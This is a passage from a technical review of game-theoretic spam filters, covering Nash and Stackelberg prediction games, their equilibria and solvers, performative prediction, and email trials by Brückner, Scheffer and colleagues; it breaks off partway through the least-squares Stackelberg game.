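The raw data would still be too large for either solver to handle easily. The largest of the four email collections has 169,612 messages and 541,713 distinct terms, so a list of 400 altered messages contains about 217 million numbers. Brückner and colleagues shrink the problem with kernel principal component analysis, which here preserves all inner products between messages and describes each message with at most as many coordinates as there are training messages. The data generator's move then has at most 160,000 numbers. This method requires assuming that altered messages are linear combinations of the original ones. A sender who wanted to carry out the move would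 also have to find a real message with the required coordinates. This problem usually has several solutions, all of which give the players the same objective values in the model.

### Restarting the solvers

The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so Brückner and colleagues tested what happens when the condition fails. They drew 400 emails at random from the email provider's collection and ran extragradient descent from a random starting point. They also ran line search on the same emails from another random point, and after each iteration measured the distance between its weight vector and the extragradient solution. They repeated this ten times for each setting, with adversary parameters of 1, 4, 16 and 64 and learner parameters above, on and below the bound.

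When the bound held, even with equality, the two solvers always reached the same equilibrium to within numerical accuracy. They also agreed whenever the parameters violated the bound by a factor of up to 4. According to the text, some runs at factors of 8 or 16 did not converge or headed for different equilibria. The legend of the accompanying plot implies factors of 16 and 64 instead, so it is uncertain how far beyond 4 the agreement broke down. Ordinary logistic regression never matched the equilibrium, so the game produces a different filter.

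The solvers' agreement below the bound is weaker evidence of a unique equilibrium than their agreement above it. The test used only two starting points for each sample of emails, one per solver, so it could easily miss a second equilibrium that few starting points lead to. Brückner and colleagues therefore conclude only that the equilibrium is still unique or that a second one is hard to find. An equilibrium exists whatever the size of the parameters, so failures to converge at larger violations of the bound indicate that the solver is no longer guaranteed to converge, not that the game has no solution.

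### What several equilibria would mean

A one-message version of Nash logistic regression shows what goes wrong when the bound fails by a wide margin. The numbers are illustrative. Take a single legitimate message with one feature, originally at $x=0$, and set both regularization parameters to 0.2. Both players want a negative score $w\dot x$, so the game contains no conflict at all. Yet it has three equilibria:

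| Outcome | $w$ | $\dot x$ | Cost to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player uses the feature | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| A high value marks spam | 1.18 | $-1.18$ | 0.36 |
| A low value marks spam | $-1.18$ | 1.18 | 0.36 |
| Learner expects high, sender expects low | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.75 |

The last row, which is not an equilibrium, shows what happens if the players aim at different equilibria, so that the sender marks the message as legitimate and the filter reads the mark as a sign of spam. The stakes are higher with both parameters at 0.01, where the loss is about 0.03 for matching choices and 4.6 for mismatched ones. The loss from a mismatch grows without limit as the parameters approach zero. The players can't work out by reasoning alone which of the two good equilibria to choose. They would need a convention or past experience to coordinate, and the simultaneous game provides neither.

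In this small game the second and third equilibria appear only when $\rho_{-1}\rho_{+1}$ drops below 0.25, which violates the bound by more than a factor of 4. The match with the restart experiment may be a coincidence, since real samples have hundreds of messages, but the example confirms that the equilibrium can remain unique when the theorem's bound is violated and that uniqueness fails once the violation is large enough.

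A unique equilibrium solves the coordination problem, but the players must still know each other's cost functions. Each function is a sum over the provider's training messages, so senders who know both functions also know those messages, the provider's regularization parameter and its cost factor for every message. The provider must also know what each change costs the senders. In the trials, Brückner and colleagues found that $\rho_{+1}$ had almost no effect on performance on held-out mail, and concluded that it is hard to estimate without labeled data from the future or other knowledge of the senders. This weakens the guarantee of uniqueness in practice, because the rule $\rho_{-1}\ge1/\rho_{+1}$ depends on a number that is hard for the provider to estimate. A provider that overestimates the sender's costs may believe its equilibrium is unique when it isn't. Choosing a larger $\rho_{-1}$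 protects against this mistake but makes the filter fit the training data less closely.

The provider can judge the assumption of simultaneous choice more easily, because it knows how it releases its filter. If senders can test messages against the filter before committing to a campaign, the learner should anticipate their response, as the leader did in the one-point example.

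## The Stackelberg prediction game for spam filters

In the Stackelberg game of Brückner and Scheffer, the learner commits to a weight vector $w$ and the senders reply to it. In the notation of the previous section, the learner's bilevel program is

$$\min_w\ \max_{\dot x}\ \hat\theta_{-1}(w,\dot x)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \dot x\in\arg\min_{x'}\ \hat\theta_{+1}(w,x') .$$

The maximum only breaks ties among the data generator's best responses to $w$. Brückner points out that worst-case training has a similar form, but takes the maximum over everything the data generator could do.

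### Why two levels are hard to solve

Bilevel programs are NP-hard even if all their costs and constraints are linear, a result for which Brückner and Scheffer cite Jeroslow (1985). A fast method for solving all of them would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

Let the leader choose numbers $p_1,\dots,p_k$ from 0 to 1. The follower makes each $q_j$ as large as it can, subject to $q_j\le p_j$ and $q_j\le 1-p_j$. Its best response is $q_j=\min(p_j,1-p_j)$, which is zero only if $p_j$ is 0 or 1. To make the sum of the $q_j$ zero, the leader must therefore set every $p_j$ to 0 (false) or 1 (true). Linear constraints on these values can express logical conditions. For example, $p_1+(1-p_2)+p_3\ge1$ means that $p_1$ is true, $p_2$ is false or $p_3$ is true. The leader can make the sum zero exactly when some assignment of true and false meets every condition.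 Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard.

The follower's constraints cause the difficulty. As $p_j$ passes 1/2, a different constraint takes effect and the best response has a kink. In the prediction game, limits on the messages a sender can write have the same effect, so the sender's response is generally not differentiable in $w$ even if both cost functions are smooth. The usual approach replaces the follower's problem with its optimality conditions and solves a relaxed version. Brückner and Scheffer considered this approach suitable only for small problems and not guaranteed to reach even a local optimum. They removed the follower's constraints instead. Work on general solvers has continued, and *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025) applies one to spam classification.

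### From two levels to one

Their reduction needs the squared transformation cost, a convex and continuously differentiable loss $\ell_{+1}$, and an unrestricted feature space, in which every vector corresponds to some message. As in the previous section, $x_i$ and $\dot x_i$ are feature vectors. Once $w$ is fixed, the data generator faces a separate problem for each message:

$$\min_{\dot x_i}\ c_{+1,i}\,\ell_{+1}(w^{\top}\dot x_i,y_i)+\frac{\rho_{+1}}{2n}\|\dot x_i-x_i\|^2 .$$

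Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\dot x_i=x_i+t_i\,w,\qquad t_i=-a_i\,\ell'_{+1}\big(w^{\top}x_i+t_i\|w\|^2,\,y_i\big),\qquad a_i=\frac{n\,c_{+1,i}}{\rho_{+1}} .$$

The sender moves each message along the weight vector by a scalar $t_i$, because any perpendicular movement would increase the sender's penalty without changing the score. The equation for $t_i$ has exactly one solution because its left-hand side rises steadily as $t_i$ grows, while its right-hand side never rises, since the slope of a convex loss never falls.

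The learner can now treat these equations as constraints and solve a program with one level:

$$\min_{w,\,t_1,\dots,t_n}\ \sum_{i=1}^n c_{-1,i}\,\ell_{-1}\big(w^{\top}x_i+t_i\|w\|^2,\,y_i\big)+\frac{\rho_{-1}}2\|w\|^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad t_i+a_i\,\ell'_{+1}\big(w^{\top}x_i+t_i\|w\|^2,\,y_i\big)=0\quad\text{for all }i .$$

For 400 messages with 400 coordinates each, 400 scalars replace the 160,000 numbers that describe the altered sample. The program also depends on the messages only through their inner products. The learner can therefore use a kernel, a function that returns these products directly, without ever constructing an altered message.

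The inner maximum can be dropped because ties among the sender's best responses do not affect the learner. The squared distance is strictly convex, so each message has only one best position in feature space. Several real messages may share that position, for example if the features record which words occur but not their order, but the filter gives them all the same score.

This simplification assumes that senders can move anywhere in the feature space. Brückner and Scheffer describe the result as a special case of the bilevel program, while Brückner's thesis calls it a relaxed version, which is more accurate for email. Real senders add or remove whole words, so they may have to move further than the model predicts, or may not find it worthwhile to move at all. The relaxed solution also gives no guaranteed upper bound on the learner's loss, because the senders' goals are not the exact opposite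 of the learner's. It would give one in a zero-sum game, where extra moves for the adversary could never reduce that loss.

Committing first changes how the learner values its weights. Write $s_i=w^{\top}x_i+t_i\|w\|^2$ for the score after the sender's reply. If the data generator's loss is twice differentiable, differentiating the constraint gives

$$\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial w}=\frac{x_i+2t_i\,w}{1+a_i\,\ell''_{+1}\|w\|^2} .$$

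A learner in the simultaneous game treats the altered message as fixed, so its version of this derivative is $\dot x_i=x_i+t_iw$. The leader counts the shift twice, because the message has already moved and a larger weight vector would move it further. The leader also divides by a number of at least 1, because a higher score gives the sender more reason to change the message. In the one-point example from the first section, the numerator is zero at $w=1$, so the unpenalized leader stopped there because more weight would gain it nothing.

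### Only a stationary point

The single-level program is still not convex, because its equality constraints contain the product $t_i\|w\|^2$ and a convex program can have only linear equality constraints. Brückner and Scheffer therefore use sequential quadratic programming, which applies Newton's method to the first-order optimality conditions and solves a quadratic program at each step. The learner's loss must be twice continuously differentiable, and the data generator's loss must be three times continuously differentiable because the constraints already contain its first derivative. A global solution of the program is a Stackelberg equilibrium by the theorem, but the solver is guaranteed to find only a point that satisfies the first-order conditions.

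Such a point can be far from the best one. If the learner's penalty in the one-point game is $0.05w^2$ instead of $0.25w^2$, the learner's cost after the reply is lowest, about 0.29, at $w\approx0.86$. It has another local minimum, about 2.12, at $w\approx-2.58$, where the learner predicts $-0.34$ for a point whose label is 1. A method that only moves downhill ends there if it starts at $w=-2$. The second minimum doesn't exist with the original penalty, so strong regularization can help here as it did in the Nash game. For squared losses, *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) avoids the problem by computing a global solution.

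### Three losses for the data generator

The choice of $\ell_{+1}$ determines what the learner expects the senders to do. Brückner and Scheffer work out three cases, two of which yield known variants of the support vector machine (SVM).

With the worst-case loss, $\ell_{+1}=-\ell_{-1}$, the data generator gains whatever the learner loses on each message, though it still pays for its changes. The negative of a convex loss is concave, so the reduction above does not apply. Brückner and Scheffer go back to the bilevel program and replace the price of each change with a limit on its size. If the learner uses the hinge loss, this gives a form of the SVM for invariances of Teo and colleagues (2007), which trains on the worst version of each example within a given set. Brückner describes the set as a ball around the original message, although the inequality printed in his thesis describes the outside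 of the ball. For a ball of radius $R$, the worst-case loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ 1-y_iw^{\top}x_i+R\|w\|\big),$$

so both classes need an extra margin of $R\|w\|$. This problem is convex in $w$, because a maximum of convex functions is convex.

However, a fixed limit on how far the sender can move a message does not give quite the same game as a penalty on the distance moved. With equal cost factors and the hinge loss, a sender penalized by the squared distance either leaves a message unchanged or moves it by $\|w\|/\rho_{+1}$. Brückner argues that each penalty has a matching limit, but the matching radius changes with the filter.

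The linear loss, $\ell_{+1}(z,y)=z$, describes senders who want a low score whatever the true class of their message. Its slope is always 1, so $t_i=-a_i$ and the constraints can be solved in advance. Every message loses $\kappa_i=a_i\|w\|^2$ from its score. If the learner uses the hinge loss, it requires

$$y_i\,w^{\top}x_i\ \ge\ 1+y_i\kappa_i-\xi_i,\qquad \xi_i\ge0,$$

where $\xi_i$ measures by how much a message misses its margin. These are the constraints of the SVM with uneven margins, which Li and Shawe-Taylor (2003) used to categorize Chinese documents.

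With equal cost factors, $\kappa=\|w\|^2/\rho_{+1}$. If the adversary parameter $\rho_{+1}$ is 4 and $\|w\|^2$ is 1, then $\kappa=0.25$, and the required margin is $1+0.25=1.25$ for spam and $1-0.25=0.75$ for legitimate mail. The sender's change lowers each score by 0.25, so a spam message that starts at 1.25 ends at 1, and a legitimate message that starts at $-0.75$ ends at $-1$. As changes are penalized more heavily, $\kappa$ approaches zero and the game reduces to the ordinary SVM.

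The lower margin for legitimate mail assumes that honest senders also rewrite their messages to get past the filter. If the squared norm is 8 instead of 1, $\kappa$ rises to 2 and the margin for legitimate mail becomes $-1$. The learner then accepts legitimate training messages with scores as high as 1, on the spam side of the boundary, on the assumption that their senders will change them. The filter blocks any legitimate messages on that side that the senders leave unchanged.

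In the ordinary SVM with uneven margins, the user chooses the margins before training, whereas in the game they depend on the trained weights. This difference affects the learner's regularization, although Brückner and Scheffer regard it as only notational. The leader accounts for the effect of its weights on $\kappa$, which adds a multiple of $w$ to the gradient and so acts like a change in $\rho_{-1}$.

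Legitimate mail can also make this version non-convex, because the loss on legitimate mail falls as $\|w\|^2$ grows. The learner's regularizer can cancel that effect. With equal cost factors and equally many messages of each class, the problem is convex if $\rho_{-1}\ge1/\rho_{+1}$, the same condition that guarantees a unique equilibrium in Nash logistic regression. This result holds for the hinge loss and also for the logistic loss, which Brückner and Scheffer used for the learner in their experiments.

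With the logistic loss, which the data generator also has in Nash logistic regression, each constraint becomes

$$t_i\Big(1+e^{-w^{\top}x_i-t_i\|w\|^2}\Big)+a_i=0 .$$

This equation has no simple closed-form solution, but it is smooth, so a standard solver can find $w$ and all the $t_i$ together. With the same parameter of 4, squared norm of 1 and equal cost factors, the score of a spam message at 3 falls by about 0.24, close to the 0.25 under the linear loss, while the score of a legitimate message at $-3$ falls by only about 0.01. The logistic loss therefore describes honest senders more plausibly. It also performed best overall in Brückner and Scheffer's comparison of filters on four email collections.

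### What each order of play assumes

According to Brückner, a learner who leads must know both players' cost functions and possible actions, and both players must minimize their own costs, as in the Nash game.

The Stackelberg model also avoids other demanding assumptions of the Nash model. The sender does not need to know the learner's cost function or training messages, because the sender only has to respond to the filter. The solution also doesn't have to be unique. If several filters are optimal, the learner does equally well with any of them, and the sender can see which one the learner chose. In the earlier example with one legitimate message and two equally good equilibria, a learner who moves first can commit to either sign of the weight, and the sender will respond to that choice.

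The learner can still misjudge the data generator's costs. Suppose that in the one-point game, with the penalty $0.25w^2$, the learner leads and chooses $w=0.64$ because it believes that $g=1$, when changes cost the data generator only a quarter as much. The learner's cost is then about 0.68, compared with 0.61 at the best weight for the true costs, $w\approx0.40$. The Nash weight of 1, chosen on the same mistaken belief, would give a cost of 0.89. In this example a wrong estimate does less harm than ignoring the data generator's reply, but a different cost function could reverse this.

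### Games in which the adversary leads

Two other models from the same period have the adversary move first. In *A game theoretical model for adversarial learning*, Liu and Chawla (2009) model spam filtering as a sequential game between an adversary and a "data miner", their term for the learner. According to Brückner and Scheffer, the adversary is the leader in this game.

Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, start with an adversary who chooses a transformation $T$ of the "bad" class. The learner sees the transformed data and chooses the classifier $h$ with the lowest expected misclassification cost. The adversary's payoff is

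$$u_b(T,h)=\int_{L(h)}g(T,x)\,f_b^{T}(x)\,dx,$$

where $L(h)$ is the set of items that the classifier lets through, $f_b^T$ is the density of the bad class after the transformation, and $g$ is the profit from an item that gets through. A heavier disguise lets more items through but makes each one less profitable. To find an equilibrium, one works out the learner's best classifier for every transformation and then picks the transformation that pays the adversary most.

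Their example is a detector that raises an alarm when a computer sends too many emails in a day. Malware that sends almost nothing would escape the detector but make no money, so the attacker picks a profitable number below the threshold. The defender could lower the threshold, but at some point the harm from false alarms on legitimate computers would outweigh the benefit of the extra detections. When neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the remaining error rate shows whether the detector has any long-term value.

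Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues justify this order of play by noting that a classifier already exists when their game begins, so the learner's move is to retune it after the data change. They use the equilibrium to choose which attributes to measure, since some attributes work well only until the adversary adapts. A lender, for example, can check whether applicants own their homes, which makes a false claim more expensive. The lender can then solve the game again with the higher cost to estimate whether the checks are worthwhile.

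Brückner objects that this order does not help a learner that has to build the next filter. A learner that can wait for the new data faces no strategic problem, as in the case of incoming mail described earlier. If it cannot wait and the adversary cannot see the filter, the two in effect move simultaneously. The objection is sound for a provider choosing its filter's weights, but it matters less to someone deciding which attributes will still be useful after the adversary's best move.

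Who leads can also depend on how quickly each side adapts. *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) credits Zrnic and colleagues (2021) with showing that relative speed determines the effective order of play and can reverse the usual roles. By this reasoning, a provider that updates its filter once a month leads when senders test new templates every hour, but would follow if it retrained every hour and the senders changed their templates once a month.

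### Retraining and performative prediction

Performative prediction is the study of models whose deployment changes the data they will meet. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the framework in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They describe the change by a distribution map $\mathcal D(\theta)$, which gives the distribution of the data after someone deploys a model with parameters $\theta$. Let $R(\theta,\theta')$ be the expected loss of model $\theta$ on the data that model $\theta'$ brings about. The performative optimum and a performatively stable point are then

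$$\theta_{\mathrm{PO}}\in\arg\min_{\theta}R(\theta,\theta),\qquad \theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\in\arg\min_{\theta}R(\theta,\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}) .$$

To find the optimum, the learner evaluates each candidate model on the data that model would induce. A stable model only has to be the best model for the data it induces itself. It is therefore a fixed point of retraining, meaning that fitting a new model to those data gives the same model back.

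Perdomo and colleagues prove that the performative optimum is the leader's solution in strategic classification, where people change their features to get a better decision from a classifier. The same is true of the Stackelberg prediction game if the altered sample replaces the new distribution and the learner's loss includes its regularizer. Because the data generator has a unique best response, the altered sample is a function of $w$, and the learner minimizes its loss taking that dependence into account. A stable filter, by contrast, is a best response to the altered messages, which are themselves a best response to the filter, so it is the learner's part of a Nash equilibrium.

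The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* mistakenly states in an appendix that "The Nash equilibrium corresponds to performative optimality," although its main text correctly says that the optimum is generally not a fixed point. In the one-point game with the larger penalty, the optimum is the leader's weight of 0.64 and the stable point is the Nash weight of 1. The term "Nash" would be correct if the follower's strategy were a complete plan of replies to every possible filter, since the leader could then gain nothing by switching, but the appendix refers to a pair of single actions. Liu and Chawla (2010), in *Mining Adversarial Patterns via Regularized Loss Minimization*, also call the solution of their Stackelberg game a Nash equilibrium. Stackelberg and Nash solutions can coincide, as in zero-sum games with a saddle point, but they generally differ.

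The distinction matters for a provider that retrains its filter on each new batch of mail, which Perdomo and colleagues describe as common practice. If the loss is strongly convex and smooth enough and the data do not react too sharply, this process converges to a stable point. The provider can easily check whether a filter is stable by retraining it on the mail it has provoked and seeing whether it changes. To confirm that a filter is optimal, the provider would have to compare it with every other filter on the mail that each would provoke. According to the survey, iterative methods are guaranteed to find the optimum only if the loss $R(\theta,\theta)$ is convex as a whole. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) looks for conditions under which a learner can compute the optimum.

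Brückner and Scheffer assume a cost function for the senders and use it to calculate how senders would respond to each filter, so they can compare filters without deploying them. A provider that doesn't trust this assumption has to deploy different filters, including some that may work badly, and estimate the senders' response from the mail it receives.

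## Trials on four email collections

The Potsdam researchers tested both games on the same mail to see whether a filter that accounts for the senders' response does better on mail that arrives later. Brückner and Scheffer compared the Stackelberg filters with ordinary ones in 2011, and Brückner and colleagues did the same for Nash logistic regression and the Nash support vector machine in 2012.

| Collection | Emails | Distinct terms | Period |
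|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 169,612 | 541,713 | June 2007 to April 2010 |
| Mailing lists | 128,117 | 266,378 | April 1999 to May 2006 |
| Private | 108,178 | 582,100 | August 2005 to March 2010 |
| TREC 2007 | 75,496 | 214,839 | April to July 2007 |

The mailing-list collection combines messages from public lists with spam from a spam trap, an address that exists only to attract spam. The private collection contains the researchers' own mail, including newsletters. TREC 2007 is a public benchmark from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Spam makes up between 65% and 77% of each collection.

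### How the researchers scored the filters

In the main trial, the researchers trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest mail in a collection, and repeated this 20 times with different samples. They then divided the later mail into 20 blocks by date and averaged each filter's 20 scores on each block. They never updated the filters, and the last block of the provider's mail arrived more than two years after the training messages.

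The score is the F-measure, which combines precision and recall. Precision $P$ is the share of blocked messages that are spam, and recall $R$ is the share of spam that the filter blocks. The F-measure is their harmonic mean,

$$F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2c}{2c+m+b},$$

where $c$ is the number of spam messages caught, $m$ the number missed and $b$ the number of legitimate messages blocked. A perfect filter scores 1.

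The second form of the formula gives a missed spam message and a blocked legitimate message the same weight, though a provider would weight them differently. The F-measure can also be high for a useless filter when most mail is spam. A filter that blocked everything would score 0.79 on a collection with 65% spam and 0.87 on one with 77%.

### An attack computed from the model

Real spammers may not play a Nash equilibrium, so Brückner and colleagues first ran what they call a "semi-artificial" test, in which they computed the senders' move themselves. The learner and the data generator each received their own 400 messages from the old mail and computed an equilibrium from them. The researchers then scored ordinary and Nash filters on the data generator's messages, both in their original form and after the equilibrium changes. They repeated this 100 times for each collection. The average F-measures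 for logistic regression (LR) and Nash logistic regression (NLR) were:

| Collection | LR, original mail | NLR, original mail | LR, changed mail | NLR, changed mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

On the provider's mail, the senders' changes lowered the score of logistic regression from 0.957 to 0.912. By the formula above, its errors rose from about 9 to about 19 for every 100 spam messages caught. Nash logistic regression made about 16 errors per 100 caught, whether or not the senders changed anything. It did significantly better than logistic regression on the changed mail in all four collections.

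The Nash models score lower when nobody attacks. On the provider's mail, Nash logistic regression loses 0.033 in F-measure if the senders do nothing and gains only 0.013 if they play the equilibrium. A provider that cared only about the average F-measure should therefore prefer this model only if it thought an attack was more than about 72% likely. The threshold is about 65% for the private collection but only about 14% for the mailing lists, where the model loses almost nothing when nobody attacks. The Nash support vector machine (SVM) loses less, scoring 0.016 below an ordinary SVM on the provider's unchanged mail and at most 0.004 below it on the other collections.

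The test also eases the worry that senders in the Nash game must know the learner's training messages, since the Nash filters still had an advantage when the two sides computed their moves from different samples. But the researchers took the attack from the same model as the defence, so the test can't show whether real spammers behave this way. It may also understate the danger to an ordinary filter, because the simulated senders played their equilibrium move against logistic regression, when senders who had probed that filter could have tailored their changes to it.

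### Results on later mail

The chronological trial used real messages from later months and years, with no simulated changes. For each pair of filters, the researchers ran a paired t-test on each of the 20 blocks in each of the four collections, 80 tests in all. They counted a win when one filter was significantly better at the 5% level. Nash logistic regression beat logistic regression 59 times and lost 5 times, with no significant difference in the other 16 tests. The Nash support vector machine beat the ordinary one 65 times and lost twice.

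Brückner and colleagues also included the SVM for invariances, which trains for the worst case. In their version, the adversary may delete up to 25 words from each spam message. Nash logistic regression beat this SVM 57 to 5, which supports the Potsdam objection to worst-case training. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of worst-case training, because the SVM's adversary can only delete words, while the Nash data generator can also add them.

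These counts are less decisive than they look. The 80 tests are far from independent, because the same 20 copies of each filter produced the results for all 20 blocks of a collection. A win also means only that a difference was significant, so a small but consistent difference counts as much as a large one.

Logistic regression beat the ordinary SVM 44 to 6 in the 2011 paper but lost to it 40 to 2 in the 2012 paper, on the same collections. The two papers tuned their filters differently, which may explain the reversal. The Nash and logistic Stackelberg filters beat both baselines by wide margins in both years, so the main finding does not depend on which baseline was stronger.

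### Which order of play does the mail support?

Brückner and Scheffer compared the two games directly in 2011. The Stackelberg filter with logistic loss beat Nash logistic regression in 16 tests and lost in 14, with no significant difference in the other 50. With linear loss, the Stackelberg filter won 17 tests against Nash logistic regression and lost 33. Against ordinary logistic regression, Nash logistic regression won 72 tests and lost none, while the Stackelberg filter with logistic loss won 57 and lost 5.

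The Nash filter in that comparison was the 2009 version, from the paper whose uniqueness proof failed. In his thesis, Brückner tested the Stackelberg filters again with the baselines of the 2012 paper, but his table of results leaves out the Nash filters. The two games can therefore be compared only through their records against the same opponents:

| Filter | Against logistic regression | Against the SVM | Against the SVM for invariances |
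|---|---|---|---|
| Nash logistic regression | 59:5 | 57:8 | 57:5 |
| Nash support vector machine | 71:2 | 65:2 | 57:3 |
| Stackelberg, logistic loss | 68:5 | 63:5 | 56:1 |
| Stackelberg, linear loss | 54:7 | 51:9 | 40:5 |
| Stackelberg, worst-case loss | 36:6 | 26:11 | 36:24 |

The logistic Stackelberg filter falls between the two Nash filters in the first two columns, and all three have nearly the same results in the third. The data generator's loss seems to matter more than the order of play, since the three Stackelberg filters differ much more from one another than the best of them does from the Nash filters.

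Even a clear winner would not have settled which order of play is right, because the senders did not write these messages in response to the filters in the trial. They were reacting, if at all, to the filters providers used between 1999 and 2010. The trial can show which filter copes best with how mail changed over those years, but not whether senders had seen a filter before changing their messages.

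It is also unclear how much of the change was a response to filters. Brückner's thesis includes a trial in which the learner sees unlabeled mail from each later block before training. He tried four ways of giving more weight to the old messages that most resembled the new ones. Except on the mailing lists, none was significantly better than ignoring the new mail. He suggests that later spam may come from entirely new campaigns, such as ones for drugs instead of watches, which no reweighting of the old messages can represent. The prediction games face a similar difficulty because they describe future spam as a reworked version of old spam. Their filters still did better than the ordinary ones, but this may be because the filters are robust to change in general, rather than because the games predict what spammers will do.

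### Where the advantage shrinks

On TREC 2007, the game filters had only a slight advantage over the ordinary ones. The collection covers about three months, and Brückner and colleagues believe its training and test messages come from nearly the same distribution, which would have left little change to prepare for.

The advantage also shrank as the training set grew. The researchers varied its size from 50 to 3,200 messages on the provider's mail and found the greatest benefit for small and medium samples. Brückner notes that real spam filters learn from millions of emails. The trials did not include a training set near that size, so it is unknown whether any of the advantage would remain in practice.

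Training time is one reason for the small samples. With the line-search solver, a Nash filter took up to 150 times as long to train as the corresponding ordinary filter. The linear Stackelberg filter was the fastest of the game models because the senders' response has a closed form, but its results were weaker. Brückner lists faster training among the open problems. In *Solving Prediction Games with Parallel Batch Gradient Descent*, Großhans and Scheffer (2015) later proposed a method in which many processors each run gradient descent on their own batch of data. A single final step combines the results, so the processors rarely need to communicate.

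The adversary's parameter $\rho_{+1}$ is harder to choose. Brückner and colleagues trained on samples from the oldest 2,000 messages and tried to choose both players' parameters on held-out samples from the next 2,000, hoping that this newer mail would already show some of the senders' changes. This worked well enough for the learner's parameter, but not for the adversary's, because it had a negligible effect on the held-out mail. The parameters had a much stronger effect on the later test mail. They settled on the fixed values of 8 and 2 mentioned earlier, which generally did best on held-out mail across many values of the learner's parameter.

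In the 2011 trial, Brückner and Scheffer tuned the parameters by five-fold cross-validation on the 400 training messages. These messages are all equally old, so they contain even less information about how senders will respond. The game filters performed best without a reliable estimate of the senders' costs, which is encouraging for a provider that also lacks one. But their success is therefore only weak evidence that the model has those costs right.

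### Predicted changes to the mail

The researchers also counted the words that the model's senders add and delete. At the equilibrium of Nash logistic regression, the senders delete an average of 31.2 words from each spam message in the provider's mail and add 22.5. In the private collection they delete 11.2 and add 24.3. On the mailing lists they make fewer than 20 changes per spam message. Brückner attributes the differences between collections to the learner's regularization parameter, which he tuned separately for each.

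Legitimate messages hardly change. In every collection, they gain at most one word and lose at most one on average. This follows from the cost functions and fits experience, since few people apart from newsletter publishers write with spam filters in mind.

The Stackelberg filter with logistic loss shows the same pattern. With $\rho_{+1}=4$, senders delete 17.6 words from a spam message and add 14.6, but make only about three changes to a legitimate one. As the penalty for changes increases, they make fewer of them, and at $\rho_{+1}=1024$ they add and delete less than one word per spam message.

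These figures are sums of fractional changes, not counts of whole words, so 22.5 additions may be small changes spread over many more words. The near absence of changes to legitimate mail is a sensible result, but the predicted changes to spam were not checked against the wording of later spam.

### Later tests

A short search found no independent replication of the 2011 or 2012 trials, and no spam test of these filters from 2026. Repeating the trials exactly would require access to the provider's mail and the researchers' own messages. TREC 2007 is easy to obtain, but the game filters gained least on that collection.

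Some later work tests related models on spam. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) use the 2011 Stackelberg model as a baseline in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* and report that their own model predicts later spam and fake reviews more accurately. The 2025 paper *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* uses four public collections, of which only TREC 2007 was also in the Potsdam trials. Another is the small linguistics-list corpus that Dalvi and colleagues used to test their classifier in 2004. Both papers propose new models, so neither replicates the original comparison between Nash, Stackelberg and ordinary filters. The newest message in that comparison dates from April 2010, and spammers have had more than sixteen years since then to change their methods.

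## The Stackelberg game with least-squares losses

The solver for Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg filters can stop at a point far from the best one, and game filters in general take much longer to train than ordinary ones. Both problems are easier to handle when the two players have squared losses, a special case called the Stackelberg prediction game with least-squares losses (SPG-LS). The learner in this game predicts numbers rather than classes. Since 2020, researchers have developed a series of faster methods for finding the game's global solution.

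### The model and the best response

*Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data* (Bishop, Gerding and Tran-Thanh, 2020) introduced SPG-LS to model people who supply data and want a particular prediction in return. For example, health insurance customers may adjust the facts they report to lower their premiums. The learner trains on a sample it has verified, perhaps at some expense, and must then predict from data it can't verify.

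Each of the $m$ training examples has a feature vector $x_i$ with $n$ entries, a true label $y_i$, and a label $z_i$ that the data generator would like the learner to predict. (In earlier sections $z$ stood for a score.) The learner commits to a weight vector $w$. The data generator, which papers on this game call the data provider, then solves

$$\min_{\dot x_i}\ (w^{\top}\dot x_i-z_i)^2+g\,\|\dot x_i-x_i\|^2$$

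for each example, where the manipulation weight $g>0$ sets the price of changing the data. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\dot x_i=x_i+\frac{z_i-w^{\top}\dot x_i}{g}\,w .$$

Multiplying both sides by $w^{\top}$ leaves an equation for the new prediction alone. With $\alpha=\|w\|^2/g$, its solution is

$$w^{\top}\dot x_i=\frac{w^{\top}x_i+\alpha z_i}{1+\alpha}.$$

The learner therefore predicts a weighted average of its prediction on honest data and the label the data generator wants. If the honest prediction is 5, the desired label is 8 and $\alpha=0.5$, the prediction after the change is 6. A longer weight vector increases $\alpha$ and moves predictions closer to the desired labels, because a small change in the features then has a larger effect on the prediction.

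Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the $x_i$, and let $y$ and $z$ be the vectors of labels. The learner's problem is

$$\min_w\ \left\|\frac{Xw+\alpha z}{1+\alpha}-y\right\|^2,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\|w\|^2}{g}.$$

The problem now has one level instead of two. It is a fractional program, meaning its objective is one function divided by another, and it is still not convex. In the one-point game from the first section, with $x=y=g=1$ and $z=0$, the loss is $(w/(1+w^2)-1)^2$. A method that starts at $w=-3$ and only moves downhill makes $w$ ever more negative, so the loss falls towards 1 and never gets near its minimum of 0.25 at $w=1$.

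### Why this game is tractable

Treat $\alpha$ as a separate variable, tied to $w$ by the constraint $h(w,\alpha)=\|w\|^2/g-\alpha=0$. Then ask whether every possible $w$ has a loss of at least some number $q$. Multiplying by the denominator turns this into a question about

$$f_q(w,\alpha)=\|Xw+\alpha z-(1+\alpha)y\|^2-q(1+\alpha)^2 .$$

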